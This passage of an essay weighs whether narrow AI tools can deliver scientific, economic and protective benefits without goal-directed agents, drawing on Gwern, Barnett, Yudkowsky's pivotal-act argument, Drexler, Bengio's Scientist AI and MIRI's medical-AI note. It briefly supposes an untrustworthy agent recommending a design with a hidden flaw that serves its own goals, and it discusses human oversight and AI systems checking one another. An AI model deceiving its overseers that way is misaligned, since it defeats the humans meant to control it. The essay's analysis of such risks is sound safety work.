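The weak point in Gwern's argument is his broad definition of an action. His list includes attention, the operation AlphaFold uses to select which entries in its tables to draw on. By that standard AlphaFold is already partly an agent, but choosing which amino acids to compare doesn't involve forecasting what will happen in the world. A fixed rule can also choose data well, as the chemist's halving rule and Scientist AI's information score do. So a system can get many of the benefits Gwern describes without pursuing any outcome outside a narrow task.

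Gwern is more convincing about tasks where success takes a long series of actions. A robot arm moving at random will almost never grip anything, so a tool trained only on records of those movements has almost no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat its best attempt so far, see how it fails and improve it. Protein structure prediction never had this problem, because experimenters had already recorded so many correct structures.

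The economic argument depends on how much of the total time people take. In Google's project to design DNA strands that attach to proteins, each round took around ten days. If a scientist spent an extra half-day approving each round, removing her would save about 5 per cent of the time. Drexler similarly holds that speed is often critical for tactical actions but quality matters more in strategic planning, where he expects senior decision makers to keep their authority. But chess is a reason to doubt this reply, because the human players eventually made their teams' decisions worse. Developers are also investing heavily in agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

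### One tool against a whole workforce

Barnett criticised the defenders of the thesis for making untestable claims, but he also doubts that tools like AlphaFold will be enough. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that could replace workers in many jobs. Medical progress depends on whole industries that develop, make and deliver treatments. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because scanners also required things like large plants for liquefying helium. For similar reasons, he doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing.

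Barnett also thinks that general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing some of the benefit. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on this point.

He is probably right about AlphaFold, which helps with only a few of the steps between a disease and a treatment. But he is comparing one tool with an entire workforce. It would be fairer to compare that workforce with Drexler's full range of services, which could include designing a helium plant and planning its supply chain. General agents would also have to wait for the plant to be built. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* similarly argues that biologists first need easier and faster experiments, and that computation alone will not produce a virtual cell. Agents could still have a large advantage in organising such work and carrying it out across many jobs.

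### Could a tool protect the world?

Yudkowsky's objection is that even a very useful tool would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of AI spreads. About two years after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, several others will be able to as well.
2. A careful developer who builds only a weak, safe AI does nothing to stop them.
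3. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a pivotal act that stops everyone else.
4. People can't do this without AI, or they could simply do it now.
5. The AI must therefore work out how to do something that people could not, against opponents who don't want to be stopped. An AI that can do this is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is using tiny self-copying machines to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He says he doesn't recommend this and uses it only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take.

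Even on this objection, limited systems could be useful in principle. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a computer-checked proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. In that case, he said, a shallow theorem prover might be a plausible way to save the world. No such offer exists, and a laboratory cannot use protein structures or collider data to stop a rival from training an AI.

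Critics mostly dispute the idea that protection has to come from a single decisive act by an AI. In his essay on open agencies, Drexler accepts that dangerous agents may appear, and he wants people to deploy many systems that together make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He says this would not require a world-dominating AI agent, though it might require a difficult degree of human coordination. His 2019 report relies on people having highly capable AI services, and using them to prepare defences, before dangerous agents arrive.

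Governments might also stop dangerous AI themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, now calls for an international halt to developing the most advanced AI. If governments could agree on and enforce a halt, the world would not need a pivotal act by a machine. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the most powerful developers would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. Meeting that condition would be very hard, but the difficulty is political and doesn't depend on how capable tools are.

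In their 2025 paper, Bengio and his co-authors are less confident than Drexler that the world can do without a powerful agent. They grant that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend people against a rogue one, because treaties can reduce that danger but not remove it. They would use Scientist AI to study whether anyone can build such an agent safely. An untrustworthy agent given the same job might recommend a design with a hidden flaw that served its own goals.

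### The medical AI that MIRI would not build

*A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech*, which MIRI published in September 2025, considers how far a narrow scientific AI could go. It imagines a single international project with no competitors or deadline, whose leaders would stop at the first warning sign. MIRI advises shutting down even this project, but says it can't honestly call success impossible and describes what it would try if it had to.

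A weak AI would read medical papers and translate only the medical facts into a special-purpose language. Researchers would then train a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learned nothing about programming, human psychology or the existence of a wider world. MIRI thinks such an AI might find cures for cancer and many diseases of old age before it showed any of the warning signs that general models already showed in 2024.

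MIRI doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. Medical facts depend on the rest of the world, so an AI that kept getting better at medicine would eventually start to infer things beyond it. Learning programming, AI research, psychology or game theory would make an AI dangerous sooner. MIRI therefore treats each new thing the AI has to know as an added risk, and would try to make as much medical progress as possible with as little risk as possible.

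Here the thesis's best-known defenders concede a lot about scientific results, but they don't concede that an AI without goals could find these cures. They expect a medical AI to need fairly general abilities to predict and to steer, so it would be a planner that knows about little except medicine, more like a chess engine than AlphaFold.

MIRI's plan and the 2026 version of Scientist AI both start by rewriting the training text. MIRI would remove the human authors from it, while Bengio and colleagues would keep them and label what they wrote as claims. Most leading developers do neither, and train general models on code, conversation and science together.

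MIRI's main reason for not trying the project is that it doesn't trust people to run it. It says it can count the people it would trust on one or two hands, and that a sensible world wouldn't put them in charge just because MIRI recommended them. So in the case where MIRI thinks a narrow AI has the best chance, its doubts are mostly about the humans who would direct it.

### What would keep people in charge?

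For scientific results, one careful team may be enough. Biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions no matter what other companies were building. The team would need a problem people can state and answers they can test, as with protein structures. If the answers became too complicated to check, the scientists would be approving work they didn't understand, like someone who retypes a DNA sequence.

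Tools could provide most of AI's economic benefits only if companies that keep people in charge could survive alongside companies that don't. They could if human decisions took up little of the total time and still improved the result, or if the law required every company to keep people in charge. Keeping people in charge gets harder as a company grows. The owner of a small pizza business can choose every recipe herself, but with thousands of employees she has to let others decide. A director with thousands of AI services would also be unable to check every plan herself. She would need other systems to check most of them, and good reasons to trust those systems. Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI could do this, provided it is at least as capable as the systems it checks.

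Protection is the most demanding case, because a single group could cause a disaster. Either everyone with access to a powerful predictor must refrain from turning it into a dangerous agent, or others must be able to stop those who try. Technical safeguards can't guarantee this once people can run the predictor on their own computers, where they can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues therefore also call for laws and international treaties. DeepMind could release AlphaFold 2's trained network without much risk of this kind, because a program built around it can only use it to predict more protein structures. With a general predictor, the same few lines of code could be used to find ways to reach almost any goal.
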